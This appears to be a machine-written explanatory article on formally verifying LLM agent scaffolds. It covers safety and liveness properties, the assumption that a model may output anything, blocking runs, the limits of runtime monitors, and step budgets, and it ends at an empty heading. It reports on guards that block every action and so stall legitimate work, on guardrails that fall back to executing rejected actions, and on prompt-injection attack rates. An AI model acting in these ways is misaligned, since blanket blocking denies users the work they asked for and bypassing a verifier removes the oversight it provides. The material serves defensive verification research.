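# Task completion when the language model may output anything: what can be proved, and what fairness assumptions add

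## What does it mean to verify a program whose model may output anything?

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification. A person or a tool writes the proof, and software called a verifier checks every step. The proof covers all inputs, whereas testing tries only some.

AI agents are hard to verify because they rely on a large language model, a neural network that produces text, and nobody can prove much about what text it will produce. In 2026 several groups avoided this problem by proving properties only of the *scaffold*, the ordinary program that calls the model, checks its outputs, runs tools and decides what happens next. They assume that the model may return any output at every call, including the worst one for the property being proved. This assumption, called the *adversarial model*, lets the proofs avoid relying on any beliefs about the model, and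 it doesn't imply that the model is hostile.

A proof that allows the model to output anything can show that an agent never does certain things, but it can't show that the agent completes its task, because the model may never output anything useful.

### A code-repair agent

Most agents run the same loop. They call the model, parse the reply, check it, run a tool, feed the result back, and repeat. In an agent that repairs bugs in a code repository, for example, the model proposes a patch, the project's test suite accepts or rejects it, and the scaffold merges only accepted patches.

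```
def repair(repo, bug_report):
    history = [bug_report]
    while True:
        reply = model(history)
        patch = parse(reply)              # None if the reply holds no patch
        passed, log = run_tests(repo, patch)
        if passed:
            merge(repo, patch)
            return patch
        history.append(log)
```

The function `run_tests` applies the patch to a scratch copy of the repository and runs the test suite there. A reply without a patch counts as a failure. The test suite is the *checker*, which decides whether the scaffold accepts a model output. The loop can exit only through `merge`.

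*ShannonProver* (2026) describes a real system built this way, which writes proofs about cryptography. A language-model agent chooses proof steps, and EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, accepts or rejects each one. Once a branch of the search finishes, a final check recompiles the whole file from scratch and rejects the proof if it contains an "admit", a placeholder for an unproved step. The agent's mistakes can waste time, but they can't get an invalid proof accepted.

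### Replacing the model with any string

The line of code that is hard to verify is `reply = model(history)`. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) handles it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, by declaring the model call as a method with no body. The verifier has no code to inspect, so it must allow for every value of the method's return type. In verification, this technique is called "havoc".

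For the repair agent, the claim is that `merge` never runs on a patch that failed the tests. Let `reply` be any string. Then `parse` yields some patch or `None`, and `run_tests` reports either a failure or a pass. If the tests fail, the `if` skips the merge. If they pass, `merge` receives the patch the suite just tested, since no line in between changes the variable. Either way, one round of the loop can't break the claim. The claim also holds before the first round, when the scaffold has merged nothing, so by induction it holds after any number of rounds.

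The argument doesn't depend on where `reply` came from, so the result holds for every prompt and every model, including models that don't exist yet. It also holds under prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, such as the bug report. An attacker who takes over the model completely can only choose the strings it outputs, and the proof covers all strings.

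Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves a result of this kind for systems with several agents. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. If each acts on its own view of the accounts, together they can exceed the budget without either breaking a rule it can see. In Sterling's architecture, agents only submit proposals. A single adjudicator sees the whole state and changes it only when every declared rule would still hold afterwards. The theorem covers any proposal, whether it comes from hallucination, a faulty tool, prompt injection or a deliberate attack.

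Other groups represent the arbitrary model as a function, called an "oracle". *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) assumes an arbitrary computable function from prompts to programs. A function always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which real models often don't, and the suggested remedy is to cache replies where this matters. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) use the proof assistant Lean to prove theorems about information flow for an interpreter that takes its oracle as a parameter. The same interpreter calls the real model, so what they proved is closer to what runs.

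There is always some gap, though. Moon and Varshney's proof covers every *typed action* (a value such as "read this file"), not every string. They trust the parser that turns raw text into these actions, and they assume that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified interface.

That second assumption is a serious one for the repair agent, because testing a patch means running code that the model wrote. Without a sandbox around `run_tests`, the patch could push itself to the main branch while the tests are running, which would leave the theorem about `merge` true but worthless. A patch could also rewrite the tests, so the suite has to come from a copy that the patch can't modify. Moon and Varshney recommend sandboxing alongside the proof.

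The specification can also be faulty. Moon and Varshney verified the main loop of PocketFlow, a small agent framework, against a policy that allows file reads only inside the workspace and tool calls only from an approved list. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But in one configuration, on an agent that didn't fit the specification template, their pipeline left one of the template's fields empty. This made the safety condition on that field trivially true, and the specification still passed all three quality checks.

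### Demonic choice

Computer scientists were reasoning about choices outside the programmer's control long before language models. In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra proposed a small programming language in which several branches can be open at once and the program doesn't determine which one runs. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2022) explains that such a program is correct only if all its possible executions give the desired result. This treatment is called *demonic choice*. According to *Edsger W. Dijkstra* (2021), the name comes from an imagined demon whose malicious choices the proof has to rule out. *Angelic choice* is the opposite, a choice assumed to favour the goal whenever some option allows it. Apt and Olderog illustrate it with a program that places eight queens on a chessboard by guessing a row for each and aborting on a clash. Under angelic choice, the program is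 correct because some sequence of guesses works.

Misra (2003), in *Demonic Nondeterminacy*, recalls that designing for the worst possible (demonic) choice first struck him as "complete madness". He changed his mind over programs that wait for a message from any of several senders. Such a program doesn't control which message arrives, so it should be correct for all of them. The same applies to a scaffold waiting for a model's reply. Misra also points out that one proof about a program with open choices covers every program obtained by narrowing those choices. A proof that lets the model output any string therefore covers every actual model.

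Whether the repair agent finishes depends on the reading. Under the angelic reading, it merges a patch whenever a passing one exists, because the model can output that patch, but under the demonic reading it may never merge anything.

### Runs, safety and liveness

A *run* is one complete execution of the scaffold, finite or infinite, written as a sequence of states. A state of the repair agent records the values of its variables, the contents of the repository, and the line it has reached. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, make every run infinite by repeating the last state of any run that ends. A *property* is a set of these infinite sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs are in the set.

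Two kinds of property matter here, safety and liveness, and both go back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Informally, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider define both precisely. Here $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ states, $\alpha$ is any finite sequence of states and $\beta$ is any infinite one.

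- $P$ is a *safety property* if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning $\sigma_i$ such that $\sigma_i\beta$ is outside $P$ for every $\beta$. Each violation is already visible at some point, and nothing that follows can repair it.
- $P$ is a *liveness property* if for every $\alpha$ there is some $\beta$ such that $\alpha\beta$ is in $P$. Every finite beginning can still go on to satisfy it.

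"Never merge a patch that fails the tests" is a safety property. A run that breaks it contains a definite bad moment, the merge, and a later revert doesn't change that. "Eventually merge a working patch", where *working* means that the patch passes the tests, is a liveness property. Even after ten thousand failed rounds, the next patch might pass. So a finite log of the agent's behaviour can prove a breach of the safety property but not of the liveness property.

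The definition of liveness lets $\beta$ be any sequence of states, including sequences that the program could never produce. A property can therefore be a liveness property even if a particular program can never deliver the good thing.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. The repair agent illustrates their construction. Let $P$ be what its owner wants: the agent merges a working patch at some point and never merges a failing one. The smallest safety property containing $P$, written $\bar{P}$, also includes every run whose finite beginnings could each be continued to a run in $P$. The added runs are those that never merge anything, so $\bar{P}$ is "never merge a failing patch". Let $L$ contain every run except the added ones, so $L$ is "merge something at some point". A run is in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ exactly when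 it merges something and never merges a failing patch, which is $P$.

For the general theorem, we still have to show that $L$ is always a liveness property. Suppose it weren't. Then some finite beginning would have all its continuations outside $L$, and so inside $\bar{P}$ but outside $P$. Removing those continuations from $\bar{P}$ would leave a smaller safety property that still contained $P$, which is impossible because $\bar{P}$ is the smallest safety property containing $P$.

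The split is useful because safety and liveness need different proofs. A safety proof rests on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, like the claim about `merge` above. A liveness proof rests on what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity shrinks as the program runs and can't shrink forever. The invariant holds whatever string `reply` contains. But in the repair loop nothing is guaranteed to shrink, because the history grows and the next string can move the program either closer to a working patch or further from one.

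Much the same split exists for programs that should produce a result and stop. *Partial correctness* means that any result the program gives is right. *Total correctness* means that the program also gives a result. Partial correctness is a safety property, termination is a liveness property, and total correctness combines them. Lamport recounts in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he began from this older pair and generalised it because few of the algorithms he cared about were supposed to stop.

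The repair agent is partially correct against an adversarial model, since any patch it returns has passed the tests. An empty infinite loop is also partially correct, because it never returns a patch.

### The progress assumption

Even with a cooperative model, proving that something eventually happens requires one more assumption, which most authors leave unstated. Suppose the tests pass but the scaffold never executes the next line, `merge`. The definition of a run allows this. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) gives a smaller example, a program that sets $x$ to 1 and then $y$ to 3. It has three potential runs, which execute both instructions, only the first, or neither. If the last two count as runs, even this program is not certain to set $y$ to 3.

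The *progress assumption*, that a program able to take a step will take one, rules out such runs. Van Glabbeek and Höfner argue that no interesting liveness property holds without it, and that ordinary implementations almost always satisfy it.

They mention a related assumption, that each step finishes once it has begun. In an agent, a call to a model over a network may never return, and a patch may contain an infinite loop that hangs the tests, so the assumption is reasonable only if something stops such steps.

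Progress rules out only runs that stall. A run in which every patch fails the tests never stalls, so ruling it out requires a fairness assumption, which is much easier to doubt than progress.

### Who verifies agents this way

The field is young. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and found 38 studies. The most mature enforcement method was runtime monitoring, which checks actions as the agent takes them, but its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences of steps. One of the 38 studies presents AgentVerify, a 2026 framework that treats the model as an unpredictable component inside a finite-state machine and checks the agent's behaviour against formulas about sequences of events. Dantas and colleagues rate it among twelve studies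 at high risk of bias, a group with problems such as limited evaluation in a single domain.

The machine-checked proofs described above are stronger evidence, but they cover less than a user might hope. Sterling leaves liveness to a separate paper. Garby and colleagues prove a "termination-insensitive" theorem, which allows information to leak through whether a run finishes. Moon and Varshney's theorem concerns what the framework emits at each step, so an agent that emits nothing satisfies it.

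One study in the survey measured both safety and task completion on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions with tools. The safeguards stopped 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than one task in twenty correctly without breaking a safety rule, because they turned to other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". They stress that it rests on a single study, and they give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine principal claims.

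## Why can an arbitrary model always block completion, and what can still be proved?

The repair agent can't merge anything until the model outputs a patch that passes the tests. Under the adversarial model such a patch may never come, so no proof can show that the agent always finishes. The same is true of any scaffold that meets two conditions:

1. Every run that reaches the goal contains at least one model output that the scaffold's check accepted.
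2. At every call to the model, there is some possible output that the check doesn't accept.

Such a scaffold always has a *blocking run*, a legal run that never reaches the goal. We can build one by starting in the initial state, letting the scaffold take its own steps, and having the model return an output that the check doesn't accept whenever the scaffold calls it. Condition 2 guarantees that such an output exists. The run continues until the scaffold stops, or forever if it never does.

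This run is legal because the scaffold follows its own code throughout and the adversarial model may return any output at every call. We never chose an accepted output, so by condition 1 the run doesn't reach the goal. This disproves the claim that every run reaches the goal.

The repair agent meets both conditions. It merges only when `passed` is true, and an empty reply always fails because `parse` finds no patch in it. Better prompts don't help, since the model can give the same blocking replies to any prompt. Adding a second model to review the patches doesn't help either, because its output can also be wrong.

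A scaffold can avoid this result only if one of the conditions is false. If it asks for a summary and accepts any string as the answer, condition 2 is false, but the check guarantees nothing about the summary. If it can fix the bug without the model, for example by reverting the commit that caused it, condition 1 is false.

A single blocking run refutes a claim about all runs, however unlikely that run is in practice, so the result doesn't predict how real models behave.

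### Three blocking runs of the repair agent

In the simplest blocking run, every reply is malformed, for example an apology with no patch. Each time, `parse` returns `None`, `run_tests` reports a failure, and the scaffold appends the log and calls the model again. After $n$ rounds the history has $n+1$ entries and the repository hasn't changed. Plausible patches that all fail the tests look much more like progress in the log, but they also block completion.

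Endless tool calls also block the agent. Most coding agents let the model read files, so suppose we add these lines to the repair agent, straight after the call to the model:

```
        path = parse_read(reply)          # None if the reply requests no file
        if path is not None:
            history.append(read_file(repo, path))
            continue
```

The model can now request `README.md` in every round. Each request is well formed and harmless, no test ever fails, and a monitor that judges actions one at a time finds no violation. The agent still never merges a patch, because the model never supplies one that passes.

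The last case is a call that never returns, for example because the model provider's server accepts a request and never answers it. The scaffold then stays on the line `reply = model(history)`, and under Alpern and Schneider's convention the run repeats that state forever. Letting `reply` be any string doesn't cover this case, because there is no reply. A limit on the number of rounds doesn't end the run, because the scaffold never finishes the round.

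*LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a larger system. It splits an agent into components that communicate through a shared log. A driver writes the model's proposed action to the log, voters add their votes, a decider writes a commit or an abort, and an executor carries out whatever the decider commits. The paper assumes the model may emit arbitrary tokens. As long as the voters judge correctly, no action that would break an invariant reaches the executor. But each component waits for entries from the others, so when one stops responding the agent can "grind to a halt". The log then holds a proposal that never gets a decision, which breaks no invariant. To reduce the harm from such failures, most components can restart from a saved snapshot and replay the log.

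### What the scaffold can still guarantee

The agent never merges a failing patch in any of the three blocking runs, because the earlier induction over rounds holds for any reply. The induction still holds with the new lines for reading files, since a round that uses them ends without a merge. It also holds when a call never returns, since the scaffold merges nothing while it waits.

The scaffold runs the tests and performs the merge itself, so no reply from the model can cause a bad merge. But a good merge requires a particular kind of reply, which the scaffold cannot supply.

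*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has an induction of the same form for a monitor built on an automated solver. The solver tests whether each action the model proposes contradicts the current state or a fixed set of safety axioms. The theorem is that every reachable state satisfies the axioms if every action passes through the monitor. This holds even when the solver rejects every action, so the theorem does not guarantee task completion.

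Sterling's adjudicator tests the state that a proposed change would produce, not the proposal itself, so even a bug in the code that applies changes can't break an invariant.

### Does only safety survive?

Four properties of the repair agent show that whether a property holds for an arbitrary model doesn't depend only on whether it is a safety or a liveness property.

| | A scaffold can guarantee it against any model | No scaffold that relies on the model for patches can guarantee it |
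|---|---|---|
| **Safety property** | Never merge a patch that fails the tests | Merge a working patch within the first 10 steps |
| **Liveness property** | Eventually report "done" or "gave up" | Eventually merge a working patch |

If we count each state of the run as a step, "Merge a working patch within the first 10 steps" is a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, because once ten states have gone by without a merge, nothing that follows can repair the run. The model can still violate it by returning empty strings until the ten steps are up. Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property without making it any easier to guarantee.

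"Eventually report 'done' or 'gave up'" is a liveness property, because any finite beginning of a run can be extended to one that reports. The repair agent as written doesn't have this property, since it never gives up. But a scaffold with a step budget, a fixed maximum number of model calls, can report "gave up" when the budget runs out. This requires only that each model call returns.

What matters, then, is whether the scaffold can bring about the outcome whatever the model returns. We can make this exact by working backwards from the goal. Let $F$ be the smallest set of states that satisfies three rules:

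- Every goal state is in $F$.
- If the scaffold moves next and its step leads to a state in $F$, the current state is in $F$.
- If the scaffold is waiting for a reply and every possible reply leads to a state in $F$, the current state is in $F$.

If the program starts in $F$, every run reaches the goal, assuming the scaffold keeps taking steps and every call returns. $F$ contains only the states that the rules require, and each state is added because of states added before it. Every step of the run therefore leads to a state added earlier, which can't continue forever. Liveness proofs need this kind of well-foundedness argument.

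If the program starts outside $F$, it has a blocking run. From a state outside $F$, the scaffold's own step leads only to states outside $F$. At a model call, at least one reply leads outside $F$, because otherwise the third rule would have put the current state in $F$. A run that always takes such a reply never reaches a goal state.

For the repair agent, with a merge as the goal, an empty reply in any round leads to the model call in the next round. So the call in round 1 is in $F$ only if the call in round 2 is, which requires the call in round 3 to be in $F$, and so on without end. The smallest set therefore contains none of these calls.

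Now suppose the agent is limited to ten rounds and the goal is to report either "done" or "gave up". The scaffold reports "done" after a success in round 10 and "gave up" after a failure, so every reply in that round leads into $F$. It follows that every reply in round 9 also leads into $F$, and so on back to the start.

### The agent that does nothing

A proof of safety alone leaves room for this agent:

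```
def repair(repo, bug_report):
    return None
```

An agent that takes no action never merges a failing patch, reads a file outside the workspace, leaks a password or overspends a budget. It satisfies every invariant that was true at the start, unless something else changes its environment. So invariants alone can't distinguish a useful agent from one that does nothing.

Stricter rules only move an agent closer to this extreme. Schneider (2000) pointed out in *Enforceable Security Policies* that ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. A monitor that enforces a stricter policy than the one we wanted therefore enforces ours as well, and the strictest policy forbids every run. Ray (2026) makes a similar point in *What Can Be Enforced?* about gates that check an agent's tool calls before they take effect. Blocking a call in effect replaces it with an action that has no external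 effect, and this never turns an acceptable history into an unacceptable one.

Ray's experiments came close to this extreme. Ray had 23 language models judge 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents under prompt injection, and set each judge's threshold so that it would miss at most 5% of the violations. At these thresholds, all 23 judges blocked everything.

Ray also ran a small agent with a gate, for 949 episodes per condition. A strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls. It cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the task completion rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of episodes.

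An agent can also fail to recover from a block. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models. After at least one block, the better model completed 21% of tasks in the simpler setting, and recovery fell to nearly zero in the harder one.

Their scaffold also had to deal with blocking runs. When the verifier rejected an action, the model could revise it, but it had at most three attempts per turn, to prevent endless loops. If the third attempt also failed, the scaffold executed it anyway, which kept the episode moving but gave up the verifier's guarantee. The researchers counted any resulting violations as unsafe.

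Balakrishnan and colleagues made a similar but less obvious trade. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an older model 48.2% of the time. A voter with fixed rules cut this to 1.4%, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. They then added a second voter, a language model that could override the rules, and the loss in completed tasks shrank to 3%. Attacks still rarely succeeded on this benchmark, but the override removes the guarantee against an adversarial model, because the second voter may also output anything. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that only conventional voters, such as rule-based checks, can give hard guarantees.

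### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's paper shows that a monitor which watches a program and stops it when it is about to break a policy can enforce only safety properties, so a cleverer monitor of this kind could not make the agent finish.

The argument starts from what such a monitor can observe, which is one run at a time, so it has to judge each run on its own. It also can't observe how a run will continue. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to stop it, even if some continuation would make it acceptable, because the program might never get that far. So if the monitor rejects a finite beginning, it must also reject every continuation of that beginning. Finally, it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, since otherwise it would never stop it.

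Suppose a run $\sigma$ breaks the policy. By the last requirement, the monitor rejects some finite beginning $\sigma_i$. It must then reject $\sigma_i\beta$ for every continuation $\beta$, so the policy meets the definition of a safety property.

Schneider illustrates the limit with a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Notifying the program of a violation, so that it can try something else, doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable policies. The repair agent gives a similar notification when it appends the test log to the history.

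A monitor can't enforce every safety property. If a policy limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource, a monitor can't enforce it, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock. If the limit is in execution steps, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the program just before the limit. A monitor could enforce "merge a working patch within the first 10 steps" the same way, by stopping the agent after step 9 if it hasn't merged one. The agent then never takes a tenth step without a merge, but the patch still isn't merged. This counts as enforcement only because Schneider's 2000 paper treats a stopped run as ending. Under the 1985 convention, the last state repeats, so the tenth step arrives without a merge and the property fails.

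Agent guardrails mostly have the same limitation. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), current systems rely on handwritten rules about forbidden actions and have no model of the task's progress. The paper proposes a gate that derives its rules from the conversation and tracks state. Such a gate could stop an agent from reporting "done" before the tests have passed, but it couldn't make the tests pass.

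Monitors that can change a program's actions are more powerful. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can suppress actions and insert new ones. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while making them appear to the program to have gone through, then release them once the whole series is acceptable.

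This lets it enforce any reasonable *renewal property*, meaning one where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. "Reasonable" means that an empty run is acceptable and that a program can decide whether any given finite run is. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit.

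Ray's example is a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton enforces this liveness property by holding each payment back until the program issues the confirmation. If the program never issues it, the payment never goes out, and the rule still holds.

Edit automata can't enforce termination, which isn't a renewal property. An endless run is unacceptable even though it has infinitely many acceptable finite prefixes, since each would be acceptable if the program stopped there.

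Ligatti and colleagues also list practical limits. A monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. It may be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't have. For the repair agent, an edit automaton could hold back a merge or insert a "gave up" report, but it could insert the merge of a working patch only if it already had one. Ligatti and colleagues do identify one case in which a monitor can finish a run by itself. If only one acceptable continuation remains and the monitor can compute it, a scaffold in that position no longer needs the model.

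Agents that act on the outside world often can't hold actions back. Ray proves that a gate that must decide on each irreversible action before it takes effect can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one action with another. Such a gate can't enforce the payment rule, because it can't undo a payment it has let through, and blocking the payment would interfere with runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Ray requires a gate to leave acceptable runs alone.

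### How recent systems state the limit

Some recent work explicitly leaves out completion. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prove that an output came from a particular agent with a declared configuration. The adversary is the host, the company or person running the agent, who might tamper with it or impersonate it. The paper lists "We do not guarantee liveness" among its assumptions. The host can delay or suppress outputs, so the guarantees apply only to results that eventually arrive. The paper leaves for future work the stronger goal of preventing the host from covertly influencing the agent by suppressing outputs or manipulating their timing.

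One of Sterling's example systems, which manages the disclosure of security vulnerabilities, illustrates the difference between safety and liveness. An organisation can publish a cryptographic hash of a report as a commitment and resolve the commitment later by revealing the report. The adjudicator ensures that every resolution refers to a published hash and that nobody resolves the same hash twice, which are safety properties. The requirement that the organisation eventually resolve every commitment is a liveness property, which Sterling leaves to a separate paper listed as in preparation.

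Sterling's architecture also has a version in which the adjudicator can refer a decision to a human. The proofs for this version assume that all activity stops until the human decides, so that the decision is based on the current state. If the human never answers, the system waits forever, but every invariant still holds.

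## What do step budgets, retry limits and timeouts guarantee?

The repair agent can run forever because nothing in its loop has to shrink. A step budget adds a number that does:

```
def repair(repo, bug_report, budget):
    history = [bug_report]
    while budget > 0:
        budget = budget - 1
        reply = model(history)
        patch = parse(reply)
        passed, log = run_tests(repo, patch)
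        if passed:
            merge(repo, patch)
            return ("done", patch)
        history.append(log)
    return ("gave up", history)
```

Suppose `budget` starts at 10. Every round lowers it by one, no line raises it, and the loop continues only while it is above zero, so there are at most ten rounds. This bound does not depend on the contents of `reply`, so it holds for any model. A liveness proof needs this well-foundedness argument, but it must also assume that the scaffold takes its next step and that every call returns.

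The second line lowers `budget` near the top of the loop because the file-reading lines in the previous section end with `continue`, which jumps back to the top. If the scaffold lowered `budget` at the bottom, each request for `README.md` would skip that line, and the model could keep the agent reading forever.

In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study a loop in which a worker attempts the task and a separate gate judges the result, with at most $m$ attempts allowed. They prove that the loop stops within $m$ attempts for any worker and any gate, provided each run of the worker and the gate ends. The loop can also stop early after $w$ attempts without progress, which is measured from the gate's evidence, not from the worker's own report. In a test with $m=10$ and $w=3$, the loop stopped after three attempts when the worker never made progress.

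The technique is older than language-model agents. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, use up a finite supply of "gas" as they execute operations. *Deductive Verification of Smart Contracts with Dafny* (2022) uses this limit to prove that contracts terminate even when they call external code. *Preventing Out-of-Gas Exceptions by Typing* (2024) notes that such proofs are not trivial even with a finite gas supply, and that the first machine-checked proof for Ethereum's bytecode required some assumptions about how much gas operations use.

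Budgets in tokens or money need a similar assumption. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) proves that an agent with a tool budget and a token budget terminates if every round that continues the loop uses at least a fixed amount $\zeta > 0$ of one of them. The loop then runs at most $(B_{\text{tool}} + B_{\text{tok}})/\zeta$ rounds, rounded up. Without a minimum, rounds that use 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would never exhaust a budget of 1. More realistically, a budget in dollars never runs out if the agent runs on a free local model.

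### "Done" or "gave up"

Whatever the model outputs, every run of the new repair agent ends with a report of "done" or "gave up", and the report is "done" only if the scaffold merged a working patch. A larger budget still doesn't guarantee the original goal of always merging a working patch, because the model can keep failing until that budget runs out. The budget needed for a given chance of success depends on how often attempts succeed, so calculating it requires assumptions about the model.

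A budget of zero also satisfies both claims. The agent then gives up without calling the model, so it differs from the agent that does nothing only in its status message.

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish five ways for a loop to end: DONE, HALT when the attempts run out, PAUSE when a human must approve something, KILLED when a kill switch fires, and ERROR when the gate couldn't evaluate the work. Only DONE is a claim about the work itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists five exits for a production loop, including a cap of typically 20 to 50 rounds, and counts only a confirmed goal as success.

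One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' own loops shows how little the other outcomes guarantee. It used up its attempts and reported HALT on every run because the agent process was returning empty output, which no log recorded. This was an accidental case of the blocking run made of useless replies, and the termination theorem still held.

A budget can also stop a cooperative worker too early. In another of their tests, a simple program was allowed ten attempts and repaired one faulty record in each. It finished when there were ten records or fewer, but with 12 or 16 it halted after the tenth attempt.

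### Bounded loops in λ_A

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) builds step limits into a formal language for describing agents. The language is a lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made of functions, with added operations for calling models and tools. An agent's loop is written $\mathbf{fix}_n\,e$, where $n$ is the maximum number of rounds and $e$ is the loop body.

The body receives two inputs. One is the current value $v$, such as the agent's history. The other is a function that runs the rest of the loop with one round fewer. To continue, the body calls this function, and to finish, it returns a value without calling it. Two rules define the behaviour:

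$$\mathbf{fix}_0\; e\; v \;\rightarrow\; v$$

$$\mathbf{fix}_n\; e\; v \;\rightarrow\; e\;(\lambda x.\,\mathbf{fix}_{n-1}\; e\; x)\; v \qquad (n > 0)$$

By Theorem 5.4, $\mathbf{fix}_n\,e\,v$ ends after at most $n$ unfoldings (uses of the second rule) if every model call and tool call ends. The proof is by induction on $n$. With $n=0$, the loop returns at once. With $n>0$, it uses one unfolding and then, by the induction hypothesis, at most $n-1$ more.

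The proof assumes that the body continues the loop at most once per round. Most agents do this, but the type that λ_A requires of a loop body doesn't enforce it. The body $\lambda s.\lambda x.\,s\,(s\,x)$ has the right type and calls the rest of the loop twice. The number of unfoldings $U(n)$ then satisfies $U(0)=0$ and $U(n) = 1 + 2U(n-1)$, so $U(n) = 2^n - 1$. The loop still ends, but with $n=20$ it can take 1,048,575 unfoldings.

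Liu checked the main theorems, including termination, in the proof assistant Coq. The Coq version represents model and tool calls as total functions, which always return a result. Liu acknowledges that real calls may not return one, because they can time out or hit rate limits.

The calculus also bounds cost. If the most expensive call costs $c$, Liu's theorem limits the cost of a loop of at most $n$ steps to $n \times c$, so 20 steps at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20. This assumes one call per round, but a typical agent calls the model and then a tool in every round. Liu's validation uses two calls per round, which raises the limit in the same example to $0.40. In that validation, a research agent with a limit of 20 steps made 15 calls, against a maximum of 40. $c$ must also be at least the cost of the last call, which is often the most expensive because the history grows every round.

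### What the loop returns at zero

When a loop runs out of rounds, the formal rule above returns the current value $v$. Liu's overview instead describes $\mathbf{fix}_0$ as "stuck", a state with no valid next step, which a caller would notice as a failure.

In λ_A, an agent that finishes normally returns its current value, just as an exhausted loop does. It does this by calling a tool named `terminate`, which Liu defines as the function that returns its input unchanged. Both loops can therefore return the same kind of string, and the caller can't tell whether the loop finished or was exhausted.

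Suppose the repair agent's loop returned its latest patch after ten failed rounds, and a separate program merged whatever the loop returned. That program would then merge a patch that failed the tests. Without the step limit, only patches that passed the tests could be merged. The limit would guarantee termination but break that safety property.

A label solves this problem, as in the `("gave up", history)` that the code above returns. λ_A has a type for labelled alternatives, so a loop written in it could also return a label. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, raises an error called `MaxTurnsExceeded` when it reaches its limit. A caller can still catch the error and ignore it, but can't mistake it for an answer.

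### Stopping when the drafts stop changing

Some loops have no test suite to end them. In a common design, one model writes an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, ends such a loop when the critic approves, the meaning of the drafts barely changes for two rounds in a row, a quality score stops rising, or the loop has run for $T_{\max}$ rounds.

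Shrivastava proves that the loop halts within $T_{\max}$ rounds for any sequence of drafts, including an adversarial one. The proof uses only the round limit, which applies whether or not the other stopping conditions are met. Those conditions may never be met, because an adversarial writer could alternate between two unrelated drafts, so that the meaning changes every time, and the critic is also a model and may never approve.

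In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava made the stronger claim that the drafts must converge to a fixed answer, but later withdrew it because nobody has shown that each revision by a language model brings a draft closer to a limit. In the experiments, the changes between drafts shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of cases.

A scaffold that returns its latest draft when it reaches a limit may also be discarding a better one. On 60 test questions, the final draft after six rounds scored 0.670 on average, while the first draft scored 0.700 and used 86% fewer tokens. The difference in scores could be chance, and the questions had short answers that left little to revise. But picking the best draft for each question with hindsight would have raised the average to 0.785.

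### The longest path through a process

The same reasoning works for processes with several stages, if every stage has a time limit and every way back has a limit on repetitions. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, describes a shared knowledge base where agents propose entries, review them, and dispute entries they think are wrong. A rejected entry can come back with new evidence. Johnson bounds the time an entry can take to reach a final state by

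$$L_{\max} = (r_{\max}+1)\,\bigl(t_{\text{review}} + d_{\max}(t_{\text{dispute}} + t_{\text{review}}) + t_{\max}\bigr)$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the maximum number of resubmissions, $d_{\max}$ is the maximum number of disputes, and the $t$ terms are finite time limits. Suppose a review takes up to 6 hours, a dispute takes up to 24 hours, and $t_{\max}$ is also 24 hours. With three disputes and two resubmissions allowed, the bound is $3 \times (6 + 3 \times 30 + 24) = 360$ hours, or 15 days.

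Johnson calls the argument a sketch, and it has a gap. It relies on every unfinished state timing out into "retracted", a final state. But elsewhere in the protocol, a dispute that times out is frozen until a human administrator reviews it. If no administrator does, the entry stays disputed forever, and the bound fails.

Designers also choose what happens when a timeout expires, and that choice affects quality. On Johnson's "fast track", the system accepts a proposed entry if no agent objects within a few hours. If every reviewer is offline, it accepts the entry unread.

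### Limits inside limits

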